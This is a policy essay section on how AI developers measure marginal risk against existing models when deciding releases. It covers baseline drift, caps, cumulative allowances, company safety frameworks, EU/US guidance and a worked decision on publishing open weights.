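### Errors that carry over into the next baseline

If an assessment misses part of a model's capability, the next evaluator may discover the error but can no longer stop the release. Suppose each developer's tests miss 2 points that users later gain with better prompts and tools. The original model scores 40. The first developer measures a gain of 3 points and releases a model that can really score 45. The next evaluator correctly measures this model at 45 and allows a new one that appears to score 48 but can really score 50. After six releases, the best model can score 70, while the measured gains alone would have brought it to 58.

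In this example, the rule becomes more permissive when someone discovers that a released model is more dangerous than its developer thought, because the discovery raises the baseline. If the model is closed, the developer could respond by strengthening its safeguards or withdrawing it.

Adding the published gains to estimate the total also accumulates their random errors. If each of six separate comparisons has a margin of error of 7 points, the margin on their sum is √6 × 7, or about 17 points, which is almost as large as the estimated gain of 18 points. Comparing the sixth model directly with the original gives the same estimate with a margin of 7 points.

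Bias can make these errors worse. Williams and colleagues note that companies may overestimate their own safeguards or underestimate a competitor's, especially under commercial pressure. They add that outsiders cannot see some safeguards, such as measures a company takes before releasing a model. If most errors favor release, they add up over time instead of canceling out.

### Why open-weight releases are a special case

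Raman and colleagues object most strongly to judging each open-weight release against the previous one, which they call "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". They see some value in comparing a new model with existing ones, but don't think the release should depend on that comparison alone. They point out that a developer can quickly withdraw a closed model but can't withdraw published weights.

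An open-weight model is a good baseline for estimating what the next release would change because it cannot be withdrawn. But nobody can undo the next release either, so a series of small increases, each estimated correctly, can add up to a level of risk that people would have rejected at the start.

Each release raises the limit for the next, which is why one increase leads to another. Slippery-slope arguments are often weak because they lack such an explanation. Raman and colleagues say that risk could easily grow exponentially as a result. This is possible if the limit on each increase is a percentage, but if it is a fixed number of points, risk grows steadily when releases come at a constant rate.

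The comparison can also be too permissive if the baseline is a closed model. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for open-weight releases that exceed the best closed models. Open-weight models that always stayed a few months behind would never meet that condition, however dangerous open and closed models became. The framework recommends other tests too, but the threshold for the most intensive testing rises as the best closed models improve.

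### Whether it has already happened

The best open-weight models have become much more capable since August 2025, sometimes in small steps and sometimes in large ones:

| Open-weight model | Date | What testers found |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | With extra training, 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 on SecureBio's tests |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
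| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | About eight months behind the best US models |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Probably the most capable open-weight model at release, and about six months behind |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Better than GLM-5.2 at cyber tasks |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Leader of Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | Leader in general ability on December 3 |

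CAISI found only a small improvement in Kimi K2 Thinking in every area it tested. A comparison with the previous model would make a step like this look harmless. The later steps were larger. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* implies that DeepSeek V4 was about as capable as the best US models of August 2025. CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. In roughly two months, the best open-weight models had therefore advanced about as much as closed models had in four months. However, DeepSeek V4 was only the best Chinese model that CAISI had assessed, so a better open-weight model may already have existed.

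AISI's 32-step attack allows a more direct comparison. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, list results for closed models, and TechInformed reports the open-weight results from a joint assessment by AISI and CAISI:

| Model | Weights | Release | Average steps completed | Completed the whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Closed | August 2024 | 1.7, with a smaller computing budget | 0 of 10 attempts |
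| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | June 2026 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | Open | July 2026 | 17 | Yes, number of attempts not given |

The best open-weight result rose from 11 to 17 steps in about six weeks, a large increase even though the steps aren't equally difficult. Comparing Kimi K3 with the closed models would not have shown this increase, because the gap hardly changed. GLM-5.2 was 11 steps behind GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, and Kimi K3 was 11.5 steps behind the leading US models of July, which averaged 28.5. Yet AISI and CAISI judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it initial access.

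A gap in months has the same weakness. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are four months behind the frontier, and that gap could stay the same for years while both kinds of model became far more dangerous. The Decoder describes a Lyptus Research study that used 291 tasks to measure how long a cyber task models could complete, in human working time. This length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open-weight models were also about 5.7 months behind. If both figures held from August 2025 to December 2026, the best open-weight models could handle tasks about seven times as long at the end as at the start, with no change in the gap. This is only a projection, because the most recent models in the study were from early 2026.

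These results are good evidence that capability has accumulated, but much weaker evidence that the ratchet problem caused it. In the ratchet problem, a developer releases a model because it measured only a small increase over existing models. OpenAI did approximately this with gpt-oss. But *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. A developer that makes no comparison can raise the baseline just as much, so better comparisons alone would not have prevented most of this growth.

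There is also little evidence of a race to the bottom. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from helping with offensive cyber operations, and SaferAI had found the same of GLM-5.2. These standards are low, but the results don't show that any other developer lowered its own in response.

No results on the 32-step attack seem to be public for gpt-oss, GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, so we can't use that test to track progress over the whole period from August 2025 to December 2026. The gap is larger for biology, where no public test with comparable scores seems to cover several of these releases. Higher scores also don't show how much actual harm increased.

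### A baseline fixed in time

One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. The Frontier Model Forum reported in June 2025 that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it assessed a model's risk before safeguards. In the example at the start of this section, a developer with a fixed baseline would report gains of 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 points, so the growth would be obvious.

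The main disadvantage is that the baseline gradually becomes outdated. Suppose a developer's limit is 20 points above the internet alone. The new model in the running example exceeds it, with an uplift of 25 points. If another company releases that model's weights anyway, every later model at least as good will also exceed the limit, including one that adds no further uplift. Blocking such a model would deny people its benefits without preventing much misuse.

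A fixed baseline also stops distinguishing between models once they have all passed the threshold. OpenAI has treated its leading models as High in biology since ChatGPT agent, so this classification can't show whether the latest model is slightly or much more dangerous than earlier ones. Telling these apart requires a higher threshold, which OpenAI's "Critical" level is meant to provide.

The Forum adds that a developer with a fixed baseline may fall behind less careful competitors, and that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. New vaccines, security software or laboratory equipment could make a 2021 baseline misleading even if no new AI models appeared.

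Data on risk without AI also become harder to find. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using historical rates, incident reports and expert judgment. Recent incidents may already involve AI, and older ones happened under different defenses. Anterola and colleagues, for instance, use an early 2026 estimate of $500 billion in annual cybercrime damage as their baseline without AI. If criminals were already using AI to cause some of that damage, the baseline is too high and their method may count the same harm twice.

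### A cap on total risk

Limiting total risk avoids the need to choose a baseline for each release. Other industries have set such limits. Koessler and colleagues describe how US aerospace regulators once had a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers during a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic release and blast pressure. The regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, roughly the sum of the old limits.

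A rocket launch has one operator, whom the regulator can stop, but AI risk comes from many developers in several countries, and people already have some of the most important models on their computers. If existing models already account for all the risk a cap allows, the cap doesn't determine which developer should act or how anyone could reduce the total. Defenses such as security updates and DNA-order screening may be the only practical way to reduce the risk from a model that nobody can withdraw.

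Estimating the total is also extremely difficult. Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm from each kind of cyberattack like this:

Expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

One estimate subtracts the harm without AI from the total harm with it, then multiplies the difference by a factor for how widely the model is available. For a model like Mythos Preview with public access, the result is about $68 billion of additional harm a year. To keep this below $1 billion, safeguards would have to reduce effective access to about 1.5% of what public access allows.

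The $500 billion baseline behind these figures has an uncertainty range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and many of the other numbers are Anterola and colleagues' own judgments. The calculation also omits the benefits of AI for defenders. It gives some support to the broad conclusion that unrestricted access would be very costly, but it can't show whether one slightly better model would exceed a cap. For biology, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose a number.

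A simpler version of this remedy uses a fixed level of capability instead of an estimate of harm. Anterola and colleagues propose stronger safeguards for any model that can complete the 32-step attack within 100 million tokens. Formally, the lower end of the confidence interval for the model's success rate must be above zero. They intended this to prevent a single lucky success from triggering the safeguards, but it doesn't, because one success in ten attempts already puts the lower end at about 0.25%.

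The main advantage of this line is that it can't move when another company releases a model. It still needs updating, because computing gets cheaper and models do better with more of it. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by as much as 59%, with no sign of leveling off. Kimi K3 completed the attack in July 2026, so open-weight models have probably already crossed this line.

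Raman and colleagues suggest setting stricter limits for open-weight models, such as halfway to the level of a human expert. A halfway limit would have come too late on OpenAI's tacit knowledge test, because gpt-oss with extra training already scored above 63% in 2025, compared with 80% for the experts' most common answers.

### A cumulative allowance

A third possibility is to let each release add a little but also limit the total increase in score since a fixed date. If the limit is 3 points per release and 10 points in total, three releases that each add 3 points leave only 1 point for the fourth.

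*CENTRY* (2026) proposes a related idea, a risk budget that limits how much risk each component of an AI system may contribute. It defines risk as the expected harm over a given period, so the budget would cover that period too. Applying it to successive releases from different companies would require a shared record of how much of the budget each company has used.

That record would be hard to keep. As the earlier calculation showed, six separate comparisons can leave an error of 17 points in the total, which is more than the allowance in this example. Developers would also have a reason to release models before their competitors used up the remaining points. A government could divide the allowance among companies in advance, but it would then have to decide how much to reserve for new ones.

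The most serious problem is a developer that doesn't take part. If it releases an open-weight model that adds 12 points, it uses up the allowance even though everyone else followed the rules. The participating companies could then stop releasing better models, which would do little about the existing risk, or agree on a new starting point. Resetting the allowance once, after a public decision, may be reasonable, but resetting it after every violation would bring back the ratchet problem.

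### Keeping an old model in every test

A much cheaper remedy is to test one old model alongside every new one. For example, developers could keep GLM-5.2 in their cyber tests for the next two years and report each new model's gain over both GLM-5.2 and the best model available at the time. A direct comparison avoids the error from adding many small gains. It also works when the test changes, as long as the evaluator runs the old model on the new test.

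An open-weight model is the best baseline because evaluators can keep an exact copy and nobody can retire it. They should also save its settings and tools. People may find better ways to use the old model over time, so it is worth testing it with both the original setup and the best current one. The difference between the results shows how much risk has grown without any new release.

Eventually the old model will score close to zero on any test hard enough for new ones. Before that happens, evaluators can introduce a newer reference model and test both for a while to compare them.

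This remedy only shows the growth, so someone still has to decide how much is too much. But a single developer can start using it today without agreement from competitors, a reliable estimate of total harm or a new law. It would also make a fixed threshold or cumulative allowance easier to enforce, because both depend on knowing how much growth has occurred since the starting point.

### The European rail rule

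European rail regulation uses existing systems as a baseline without allowing risk to increase step by step. Williams and colleagues describe a principle called GAMAB, from a French phrase meaning "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the best existing ones. This would be like changing the allowance in the opening example from 3 points to zero. If a new rail system is safer than the old one, it can also become the standard for the next, so the standard can become stricter over time.

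The rail rule works partly because the existing level of safety is acceptable and a new rail system often replaces an old one. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for AI systems that replace an existing process in an organization, where the new system should bring an improvement without adding risk. An open-weight model doesn't replace its predecessor, because people can keep using both. If the rule were applied to the total risk of misuse, it would block almost any open-weight model with new dangerous capabilities, unless better defenses made up for them.

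The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to safety standards at least as strict as those currently in use across the industry. This resembles the rail rule, but the commitment would weaken if the least careful companies lowered the industry's standards. The rail rule doesn't let an operator justify a more dangerous train by pointing to a competitor's recent crash.

"No more dangerous" is also difficult to apply exactly, because no test can prove that an increase is zero. Evaluators have to allow increases within some margin, much as a non-inferiority trial allows a new drug to be slightly worse than an existing one, and these increases can add up across releases. Medical researchers use the term "biocreep" for the same problem in drug trials, where each new drug is slightly worse than the last but still within the margin. Comparing every new model with the same older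 model, as well as with its predecessor, would catch this buildup.

The rail rule suits the safeguards on a closed model better, because the new version usually does replace the old one. The early version of GPT-6.2 Astra that rarely refused would have failed a requirement to be at least as safe as the model it was replacing, even though its measured capability on the same test had fallen slightly.

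## Using the comparison in a release decision

A comparison with existing models can inform three different decisions, and each needs its own baseline:

| Decision | Suitable baseline | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the new model cross a capability threshold? | Tools of a fixed year | The answer shouldn't change because a rival has released something |
| Can the developer weaken its safeguards because a rival's are weaker? | The rival's model, with the safeguards it really has | What matters is what attackers could get anyway |
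| Can the developer publish the weights? | The best open-weight model, with its refusals removed | Nobody can withdraw either model afterward |

If a new model adds little to what people can already do with models they can download, that may be a reason to publish its weights, but it doesn't show that the model is below a threshold.

Thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to competitors' models, some explicitly and some only by implication. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 is apparently still current. OpenAI (2026) published a second framework in May 2026 and called the older one "the foundation" of its approach. The wording below for the other four companies comes from their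 2025 frameworks.

### Deciding whether a model crosses a threshold

In the running example, 20% of people succeed with the internet alone, 35% when they also have the existing open-weight model, and 45% with the new model as well. The companies' rules would produce very different uplift figures from these numbers:

| Company | What the new model is compared with | Uplift in the example |
|---|---|---|
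| OpenAI, for known biological and chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 | 25 points |
| Anthropic, for novel biological and chemical weapons | The best AI models of 2023 | 25 points, or less if the 2023 models already helped |
| Microsoft | Current tools, including open-weight models | 10 points |
| Amazon | Public research and "existing tools, such as internet search" | 10 or 25 points, depending on whether AI models count as tools |
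| Meta | A world without "this particular model" | No figure, because the test is whether the harm would happen at all |

OpenAI repeated its 2021 baseline in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how it complies with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a fixed baseline that includes AI. A model crosses the threshold for novel weapons if it can replace experts whom a well-funded team would "otherwise" have to recruit, and a footnote defines "otherwise" as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Under either rule, a competitor's release this year can't make a new model look less dangerous.

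Meta's 2025 test was the most permissive. A model reached Meta's "critical" level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning the catastrophe would not occur without it. In the running example, some people succeed without the new model, so on a literal reading the model could never be critical, no matter how many more people succeed with it. Two equally capable models released on the same day would also both pass, because each company could point to the other's model. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applied the test. Meta has since published a second version of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, so the test may have changed.

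### Lowering safeguards because a rival's are weaker

OpenAI added a section on marginal risk to its framework in 2025. The section applies if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability and doesn't protect it with comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It can then reduce the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability, but only if:

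- it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- it publicly acknowledges the change, and
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this.

The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it is weak on its own. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of attempts at misuse and a rival's stopped 60%, OpenAI could weaken its safeguards to 61% and still be more protective. The first condition has to rule this out, but the framework doesn't define a "meaningful" increase.

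OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using this section. When its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors. A competitor's careless release could therefore influence an ordinary decision, and the duty to acknowledge a change publicly might not apply.

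Anthropic's position has changed more than any other company's:

| Date | Treatment of other companies' models |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic compared its models with a baseline without language models, so rivals' models didn't count. It might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and only in consultation with government authorities. |
| October 2024 to February 2026 | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. |
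| Since February 2026 | Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it can rely on a marginal-risk argument if it follows extra procedures. |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic later dropped that approach because the total risk depends on several developers. It argues that if one paused and the others didn't, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

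The current version, from July 2026, has two main protections against misuse of this argument. If Anthropic finds that the industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by its own small contribution, it has to publish:

- what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with competitors',
- how the comparison affected its risk assessment,
- the benefits of keeping its models available or developing better ones, and
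- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Normally the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy decide, but if the argument plays "a major role", Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. This requirement is better than OpenAI's clause in one respect, because people other than the company's top executives have to agree. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small, but it doesn't promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

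Comparisons with rivals can also raise standards. Anthropic says it will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safety measure if that measure is much better than its own and would cost about the same to adopt. It makes stronger promises, including to delay development, for cases where it has a clear lead or where all its main competitors can make a strong case for safety. These stronger promises apply only to models that cross its threshold for automating AI research, so they would not cover a model whose only danger was misuse.

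Reactions to the rewrite were mixed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI welcomed the new reports and thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company wouldn't follow. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who helped METR develop the original idea in 2023, says one aim was to create urgency. If a company has said it can't safely train a model without certain protections, its staff have a strong reason to finish them on time. A clause that lets the company go ahead because a rival lacks those protections weakens that reason.

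By contrast, in September 2025 Google DeepMind removed its February 2025 statement that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. It kept a narrower provision about security, meaning protection of the model's weights from theft. Under that provision, it may lower the recommended level of security if a model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of publicly available models with weaker security, or if the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

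### What a company would have to know

To use one of these clauses properly, a company has to show that the rival's model is dangerous enough, that its safeguards are weaker, and that matching those safeguards would not add much risk. Williams and colleagues think each step is difficult. Two companies may use different methods that work equally well, so a missing filter doesn't prove that a model is less protected. Companies also seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they probably can't measure a competitor's. They could partly solve this by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025.

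Lowering safeguards can also hurt the company itself. Williams and colleagues suggest that a company could face greater legal liability if it recognized a risk, protected against it, and then removed the protection because of a competitor, since it could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable. Strong safeguards can also help a company attract customers and staff, so it doesn't always benefit from matching a careless rival.

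No developer seems to have publicly invoked one of these clauses. OpenAI's framework would require it to announce such a change, and it does not appear to have done so. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses for safety while others push ahead, had "not yet arisen". Anthropic did relax the biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5 in August, but reportedly because of false alarms rather than a competitor.

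According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August risk report assesses both absolute and marginal risk. Assessing both doesn't by itself mean that marginal risk determined any decision. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic's report leaves cyberattacks out of its main threat models, even though the evidence about open-weight rivals is strongest there.

Mowshowitz complains more broadly that companies no longer treat their thresholds as binding. If a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, he expects the company would change the threshold or find a way around it. He accepts that rules sometimes need to become more lenient, but thinks companies should be willing to make real sacrifices before changing a rule in response to a model they are about to release. A baseline that shifts as competitors release new models makes this problem worse, because a company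 can get a more lenient result without changing its rules.

### European and US guidance

The EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code requires companies to protect their models' weights from theft, but exempts a model if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download.

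This is a sensible use of an open-weight baseline, because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one. The exemption doesn't cover a model that is as good as the open-weight one. A company relying on the exemption should still check that its model isn't better at a particular harmful task.

Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the code lets companies make the same comparison for safety measures, such as refusals and filters. The argument is weaker for these measures because a filter on a popular chatbot can stop people who would never download and run an open-weight model, whereas someone who could steal a company's weights could almost certainly run one.

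The code also lets a company do less testing if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and the company must not expect it to cause harm in materially different ways or know of any other difference that would increase the risk. The reference model generally must have been through a full risk assessment or been on the market before the code came out. The company must also know enough about how the reference model works, which in practice usually means using one of its own.

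These conditions deal with most of the problems of comparing a model with its predecessor. The benchmark requirement is the weakest, because two models can easily get the same score on a saturated test.

US guidance is older and less specific. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict the publication of model weights for the time being, but to collect evidence so that it could act if the risks grew. NTIA considered the marginal risks and benefits of open weights compared with closed models and other existing technology. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also emphasized marginal risk in the January 2025 draft of AI 800-1, its guidance on misuse. Neither document binds developers or limits how much risk a model may add. Both were published before any of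 the open-weight models that would now be reasonable baselines.

### Publishing the weights

A developer can't simply reuse its assessment of a closed model when it decides to publish the weights. OpenAI's framework lists the release of weights among the changes that can invalidate an earlier assessment and require a new one. If people will be able to train the model themselves, the framework also calls for testing a version with extra training, which OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

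Tse and colleagues offer the most detailed rules for this decision. Their framework, published in November 2026 by the Beijing-based organization Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, starts with a comparison between the new model and the best closed models:

| Position of the new open-weight model | Recommended scrutiny |
|---|---|
| Better than the best closed models | The most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release |
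| About equal to them | Standard tests and shared safety guidance |
| Well below them | Simplified tests and self-regulation by the community and industry |

The framework then puts the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for versions that people modify to cause harm | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with protective measures | Release in stages, restrict access to approved users, or offer the model online while considering whether to publish the weights |
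| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend the release until a new assessment |

A model's zone depends on its absolute risk, while the amount of testing depends on its distance from closed models. An open-weight model could therefore belong in the red zone but get only simplified tests because closed models are much more dangerous. Letting either measure trigger more testing would be safer. Tse and colleagues do recommend that developers periodically review whether accumulated progress has changed the right threshold for release.

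The framework considers four factors when it sets thresholds: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. Because of the last factor, a model could be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable next year, once companies have fixed more software flaws or started to screen DNA orders more carefully. Tse and colleagues also argue that an open-weight model should cross a threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because more people can modify it and nobody can supervise them. They don't say how much lower, or give numbers for any of the zones, so two careful developers could classify the same model differently.

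Open-weight models differ most from closed ones in the yellow zone. A developer can manage a moderately dangerous closed model by checking who its users are and filtering what they ask. After publishing the weights, the developer has to rely mainly on the model's own safety training, which people can remove by training it on a small number of examples. In one line of research, training on as few as ten unrelated examples undid "unlearning", a method meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Removing hazardous material from the training data works better, though a user can still supply it later. Under the framework, developers should therefore report wider uncertainty about the remaining risk of an open-weight model.

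Tse and colleagues use Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as their example of a staged release. Z.ai let security partners test the model first, citing its possible harmful uses. This account comes from Z.ai itself, and it includes no results from the partners' tests and no criterion that would have stopped the release of the weights. We therefore can't tell whether the stages affected the decision or only delayed it. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques usually got past the model's safeguards, so the stages did not produce lasting protection.

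### Benefits and irreversibility

A measured increase in risk isn't enough reason to withhold a model. Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model for flaws and check its developer's claims, and some safety research is impossible without access to the weights. A hospital can run the model without sending patients' records to another company. Security teams can adapt it to protect their own networks, and people can train it to work better in languages that large companies neglect. Open weights also spread influence over AI beyond a few companies and countries. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* accepts that benefits like these may outweigh the added risk.

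Developers should measure the benefits of a release against the same baseline as its risks. Counting all the benefits of openness but only the marginal risk is an unfair comparison. If a good open-weight model already exists, hospitals and researchers can use it, and a slightly better one adds only a little to what they can do.

The usual reply to the argument from benefits is that nobody can undo the release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a model's weights would bring 10 units of benefit beyond what people get from using it online. There is some chance, p, that the model is far more dangerous than the tests suggested. If so, the harm would be 150 units with the weights public, but only 15 if the developer could withdraw the model after discovering the problem. Publishing is better only if:

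10 − 150p > −15p

This is true when p is below 10/135, or about 7.4%. If the developer thinks there is a 10% chance of a serious mistake, it should keep the model online for now. If a few months of use and further testing bring the estimate down to 5%, it should publish. A staged release gives it time to gather that evidence.

Waiting also delays the benefits of a release. The irreversibility of a release matters less if another developer is about to publish an equally capable model, but that developer could still decide not to.

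### A worked decision

A company has finished the new model in the running example and wants to publish its weights. It tested the model with its refusals removed. Before the tests, it adopted three rules:

- A model needs stronger safeguards if it raises the success rate by at least 20 points over the internet alone.
- Under the marginal rule, the company can publish the weights if they add no more than 12 points to what people can do with existing open-weight models.
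- Under the absolute cap, it can publish if no more than 40% of people would succeed with everything available, including the new model.

The limits are invented, and a real cap would also have to cover how many people try and how much harm each success does.

The new model raises the success rate by 25 points over the internet alone, so it needs stronger safeguards. This finding doesn't depend on any other company's model. The other two rules give different results on whether the company can publish the weights. The new model raises the success rate by 10 points over the existing open-weight model, which the marginal rule allows, but the resulting 45% is over the cap. If the company requires a model to pass both rules, it can't publish the weights.

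Other cases show what each rule misses:

| Model | Success rate before | Success rate after | Marginal rule | Absolute cap | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The existing open-weight model, when it first came out | 20% | 35% | Withhold | Publish | Withhold |
| The new model | 35% | 45% | Publish | Withhold | Withhold |
| A weaker version of the new model | 35% | 39% | Publish | Publish | Publish |
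| An equivalent model, after another company has published the new one | 45% | 45% | Publish | Withhold | Withhold |

The cap stops the success rate from continuing to rise through a series of increases that the marginal rule permits. The marginal rule is still needed because the cap alone would have allowed the first model's 15-point jump in a single release, which gives defenders little time to respond.

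The cap works poorly in the last case, where withholding the model protects nobody. The company could make an exception for models that add no measurable increase when the total is already over the cap. The exception would need a strict definition of "no measurable increase", such as an upper limit of 2 points, and a fixed reference model to keep small increases from adding up.

The figures are also uncertain. If they come from a trial with 373 people per group, the 95% interval for the 10-point increase runs from about 3 to 17 points. The model passes the marginal rule if the rule applies to the best estimate, but fails if the whole interval must be below 12 points. The company should choose between these two versions of the rule before it sees the results.

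It still has other choices. Suppose it offers the model only online, with safeguards that stop four out of five people from getting harmful help. The success rate would then be:

0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 45% = 37%

This is a 2-point increase and is below the cap, so an online release satisfies both rules. If someone finds a way around the safeguards and half of the attackers can use it, the total rises to 0.5 × 45% + 0.5 × 37% = 41%. That is just over the cap, but the company can fix the problem or withdraw the model.

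Better defenses could also change the result. If DNA screening or security updates cut everyone's chance of success by a fifth, the success rate would fall from 35% to 28% with existing tools and from 45% to 36% with the new model. The company could then publish the weights under both rules. It should wait until the defenses are working, because planned defenses don't yet protect anyone.

Now suppose that the company has released the model online, and a rival releases an equally capable closed model with almost no safeguards. If 70% of attackers know about the rival's model and use it, the overall success rate becomes:

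0.7 × 45% + 0.3 × 37% = 42.6%

If the company dropped its own safeguards too, everyone could get the same help and the rate would be 45%. Its safeguards still prevent 2.4 successes for every 100 people who try. The marginal rule might allow the company to drop them, but the combined rule wouldn't, because the total is already over the cap. Under OpenAI's clause, the decision would depend on whether 2.4 points is a "meaningful" increase. The calculation also assumes that nobody gains by using the two models together. If some people did, the safeguards would be more valuable.

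### What a report must state

Outside reviewers who see the evidence can still disagree with the company's conclusion. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. METR had seen some material that wasn't public. Readers with only the published version have less evidence, so Anthropic now discloses each redaction and tries to give a brief reason for it.

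For someone outside the company to check a decision based on existing models, the report needs to state:

- **The decision and the rule.** Whether the comparison supports a threshold finding, weaker safeguards or the release of weights, and which version of the company's policy applies.
- **The baseline.** The cut-off date, the exact models and versions, who could run them, and why the evaluator left out any strong candidate.
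- **The test conditions.** The tools, number of attempts, extra training and treatment of refusals for each model.
- **Several uplift figures.** The increase over the internet alone, over the predecessor, over the best open-weight model, and over all existing models together. A reader who disagrees with the main baseline can then use another.
- **The total.** The success rate with everything available, since a report that gives only increases hides how high the risk already is.
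- **The uncertainty.** The interval around each figure, and whether the company applied its limit to the best estimate or the upper end.
- **The limit.** What increase and what total the company would have found unacceptable, with evidence that it chose these before seeing the results.
- **Any reliance on a competitor.** Which company's model, how the developer tested it, how it knows that the safeguards are weaker, and how much the argument affected the decision.
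- **The benefits.** What they are, measured against the same baseline as the risks.
- **Who approved it.** Including whether anyone outside the management team had to agree.
- **What would change the decision.** For a closed model, the findings that would lead the company to restrict or withdraw it. For an open-weight model, the findings that would have stopped the release, and what the company will do if it discovers them too late.
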